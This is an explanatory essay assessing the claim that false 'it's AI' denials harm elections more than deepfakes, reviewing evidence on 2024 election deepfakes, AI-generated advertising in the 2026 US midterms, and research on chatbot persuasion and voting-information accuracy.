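Indifference would be harder to overcome than doubt. Someone who doubts a recording may change her mind when a journalist confirms it, but confirmation won't matter to someone who doesn't care whether the recording is real. A politician whose supporters don't care would have little need to deny that a damaging recording is real.

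Persily raised this as a possibility, and the evidence for it is mixed. In three experiments, Schiff and colleagues found that false denials raised support for the politician without clearly reducing belief in the scandal. Some participants may have rewarded the politician for seeming strong, or for sharing their dislike of the press, whatever they thought had happened. But the question about belief was ambiguous. When the researchers asked in the fifth experiment whether the politician "really said" the words, 44 percent of those who saw no response agreed, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who read a denial. So the denials changed at least some people's minds about the facts.

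Two other academics told Axios how people might lose interest in the truth without deciding to. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, said footage of a public figure doing something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings even when they know it is synthetic. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said constant vigilance is tiring, and people may come to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

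## What did AI do in the elections of 2024 and 2026, and does his judgment hold?

After the 2024 elections, Persily told Stanford Engineering that there had been "millions of examples" of synthetic media around the world, but few that had any impact. In the same answer, he said that politicians dismissing true material as fake was a "more ubiquitous" phenomenon. The evidence is much better for the first claim, which could be right even if the second is wrong.

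### Fakes in 2024

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, is a useful test of the first claim, although it measures intent and cost rather than effect. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. For each, they asked whether someone had meant to deceive and, if so, how much similar content would have cost to make without AI.

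In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody meant to deceive. The most common honest use was campaigning. Candidates or their supporters used AI to campaign in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seem to have wanted to improve their material rather than mislead voters. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed his messages and openly used a clone of his voice to read them out. In Venezuela, journalists used AI avatars to present news critical of the government so that the government could not punish them.

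For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for a few hundred dollars at most. Steve Kramer's robocall in New Hampshire played a fixed recording, so he could have hired an impersonator to make it. One video in the database used a hired stage actor rather than AI.

The estimate is convincing for a single fake, but hundreds of versions in several languages would cost far more than a few hundred dollars. An impersonator might also refuse the job or tell a reporter about it.

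WIRED's count of 78 is far below Persily's millions because WIRED listed only cases that people had noticed and reported, while Persily was talking about everything anyone had made. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had 133 entries. Noticed cases are the better guide to impact, since a fake that no reporter came across probably did not swing a national election. Some unreported fakes may still have spread in closed groups, as the Slovak clip partly did.

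In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) gathered estimates of how much circulating misinformation involved AI and found that the share was small in every case.

| Place | What people examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1 percent |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9 percent |
| United States | Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project recorded | About 6 percent |
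| Worldwide | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35 percent |
| Worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified on Meta's platforms | Under 1 percent |

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, counted viral cases instead. It found 16 in the UK general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined.

These figures are probably too low, because fact-checkers cannot count AI fakes that look like ordinary photographs. But the undercount would have to be large to change the conclusion. Logically Facts identified about 23 AI fakes, and would have had to miss roughly 150 more for the true share to reach a tenth.

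Cheapfakes were much more common than AI-generated content. In the US, the News Literacy Project found them seven times as often. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi.

Kapoor and Narayanan think crude editing is enough because people accept misinformation mostly when it fits what they already believe. A more realistic fake adds little for someone who already agrees, and is unlikely to convince someone who doesn't. Persily made a similar point when he told legislators that people believe lies because their leaders repeat them. Kapoor and Narayanan add that their reasoning may fit best in polarised countries with close races, where voters already have as much partisan material as they want. It applies less well to a local contest that few voters know anything about.

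### What a lack of visible effects can show

Simon and Altay argue that if AI content had swayed voters in large numbers, it would have left traces, such as results that differed sharply from the polls. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

A subtle effect could still decide a close race. Suppose a million people vote in a state and a fake persuades 3,000 of them to switch from one candidate to the other. The gap between the candidates changes by 6,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so pollsters would not notice. Jackson and Conroy also warned that local races might be more vulnerable than the presidential one, because many local newspapers have closed, leaving fewer reporters to expose a fake.

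However, research on political advertising makes even small effects less likely. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months and found only minimal effects. A deepfake may be more persuasive than an advert because it looks like news of a scandal, but it would have to be much more persuasive to matter after a single viewing.

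Persily's first claim therefore holds up well for national elections, if "few had any impact" means few had an impact that anyone could detect.

### How common were false denials?

The best-known false denial of 2024 was Trump's claim that AI had generated the crowd at Kamala Harris's rally. "There was nobody at the plane," he wrote. People who agreed with him pointed out that the crowd did not appear in the reflection on the side of her plane, but that was because the plane was angled away from the crowd.

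Trump was denying a rival's popularity rather than his own misconduct, so experiments like those of Schiff, Schiff and Bueno are little help in judging whether his claim worked. The claim was also unusually easy to disprove, because so many people had seen the crowd. If a politician denied a secret recording made in a private room, fewer witnesses could contradict him.

Jackson and Conroy give two examples that are closer to what Chesney and Citron had in mind. Roger Stone, a political operative allied with Trump, insisted that a potentially incriminating recording of his voice was an AI forgery. In Argentina's 2023 election, candidates claimed both that authentic videos were deepfakes and that deepfakes were real.

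These cases show that politicians use the tactic, but not how often. Persily gave no figure when he called it more ubiquitous, and Simon and Altay cite counts of fakes from several countries but no count of denials. A database of AI-made content would leave out Trump's claim about the crowd, because nobody had used AI to make anything. Counting false denials would also take more work than counting fakes, because a researcher would have to collect the denials and then establish which recordings were genuine. That may be impossible when only the people in the room know what was said.

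It is also unclear what Persily was comparing. False denials are very unlikely to have outnumbered the millions of pieces of synthetic media. Just before making the claim, he said that fakes were not deceiving people into changing their votes, so he probably meant that denials were more common than deceptions of that kind. This is more plausible, but it counts every denial a politician makes and only the fakes that change someone's vote.

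The claim is much weaker if only successful denials count. Simon and Altay report that systematic research has not yet shown that the "it's just AI" defence is widely successful. They doubt that AI gives politicians much advantage over "plain old lying", because a denial works mainly on people who already trust the person making it.

There is better evidence that people doubt too much in general. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false but tend to be too sceptical of true news. This fits Persily's view that lost belief in the truth is the bigger problem, but it does not show that AI caused the scepticism. A small German experiment comes closer to showing that AI is a cause. People who saw a deepfake gave less credibility to all types of media afterwards, even after the researchers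 told them it was fake. However, they saw only one short clip, and the researchers did not check whether the effect lasted.

### The 2026 midterms

Persily joked that a deepfake has little impact if it "occurs in the forest" with nobody there to see it. That was true of most political deepfakes in 2024. In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, Deck (2026) reports that US campaigns spent that sum to put AI-generated adverts in front of voters, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 percent of the adverts, according to Deck.

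The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 such adverts by May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the count at 164 in early September, with spending of just under $80 million. By October the totals had reached 220 adverts and $137 million. The equivalent spending for the 2024 cycle was $50,000, according to People's Daily Online's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

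The researchers looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports about AI adverts and watched for AI visuals in the adverts they were already tracking. They would have missed adverts with hard-to-spot AI content that nobody had labelled or reported, so they treat their totals as minimums.

Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, explains that the total covers adverts made "at least in part" with AI, which can mean anything from a background image to a full deepfake. The total therefore doesn't show how much was spent on deception. Some of the adverts were plainly unreal, such as the cartoonish ones for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, which Axios compared to memes.

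More than 70 percent of the AI campaign videos did not disclose that they were made with AI, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The true share may be higher, because searching for disclaimers makes labelled adverts easier to find. This is discouraging for Persily, who favours disclosure labels, but it does not show that campaigns broke the law, because state rules differ and many cover only material that could deceive voters.

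One of the most realistic adverts came from Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for the US Senate in Texas. It showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, making remarks about biological sex, God and Christianity. Talarico had made remarks like these, but the advert combined them, changed some of the wording and removed some of the context. By June a conservative nonprofit had already released several AI-generated adverts attacking him, according to *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026). Experts described them as part of a change in political advertising.

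The Paxton advert is hard to place in a ranking of fakes against denials because it could mislead viewers about what Talarico said, but also gave him a good reason to disown the words, including those he really had spoken. Sarah Kreps of Cornell thought Paxton would probably have done better to present the real quotations on their own. If she is right, using AI weakened an attack that already had some true material.

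The altered footage of ballot counting in Los Angeles County, which people used to allege fraud in California's June primary, also combines the two harms. Anyone who believed the footage had reason to doubt a genuine result. Election officials worry about this too. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes survey findings in which officials' main concerns were the accuracy of AI-generated election content and its effect on public trust in elections.

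None of these figures shows whether the adverts won votes. Bode and Groome published their article 16 days after the election, but it describes research that academics and policy experts had discussed at Georgetown University just before the vote. Persily spoke to Axios in September, so his remarks about the midterms were a prediction. We also can't tell from the spending how often politicians dismissed real recordings as fake. The spending does show that limited reach, one reason deepfakes had little effect in 2024, no longer applied to some of the AI content of 2026.

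### Persuasion by chatbot

Persily ranks two harms against each other, believing what is false and doubting what is true. Simon and Altay list other common fears about AI and elections, including messages tailored to each voter and close relationships between people and chatbots. Both of these are worries that AI will be good at changing people's minds.

A deepfake makes a false claim about an event, such as that a candidate discussed rigging a vote. It works only while people think it is real, so a journalist who exposes it can undo some of the damage. A chatbot can persuade voters with arguments and answer their objections as they raise them. Every fact it uses may be true, and then there is no forgery to expose. A chatbot can also mislead by leaving out the facts that count against its side, which is harder to prove than a faked voice.

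Experiments show that chatbots can change minds in this way. In their July 2025 review, Simon and Altay cite two studies by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and their prejudice towards undocumented immigrants. The chatbots seem to have succeeded by offering facts and answering each person's arguments. Simon and Altay add that chatbots were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, though their comparison covers only research published by mid-2025.

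In the study of conspiracy theories, the chatbot reduced belief in false theories but not in true ones, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra programme. This suggests that a chatbot persuades better when the evidence supports its claims, in which case it would help an honest campaign more than a dishonest one. Simon and Altay caution that nobody yet knows how much a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on its being right.

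The main limit is how many voters will have such a conversation. Participants in an experiment talk to a chatbot because researchers ask them to. Simon and Altay cite research from 2025 finding that traditional campaign methods were still easier to use on a large scale. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which only 8 percent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. They also report that Jonathan Nagler of New York University analyzed queries to Grok and ChatGPT and found that between 5 and 18 percent were political. Most of those were requests for facts, such as the date of the election, rather than for advice on whom to support.

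Suppose everyone in that 8 percent talked to a chatbot, every chatbot argued for the same side, and each conversation moved opinion by 20 points on a 100-point scale. Average opinion among all adults would then move by 1.6 points. These assumptions are generous, because rival campaigns would argue for different sides and some of the effect would probably fade. An opinion is also easier to change than a vote. But many elections are closer than that, and the audience could grow. As Bayar notes, campaigns are using chatbots more, so voters may not have to seek out these conversations.

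For now, more voters may depend on chatbots for facts than for opinions. Kevin Greene of Princeton, whose work Bode and Groome also describe, tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on when, where and how to vote, and on who is eligible. Accuracy was mostly about 92 to 95 percent, but it was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Even at 92 to 95 percent, between one answer in 20 and one in 12 is wrong, which supports the limits Persily wanted on chatbots that answer such questions.

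Persily had considered persuasion and warned state legislators that AI might be used to manipulate people. But his claim that doubt does more harm than fakes does not cover how either compares with a chatbot that changes people's minds by argument.
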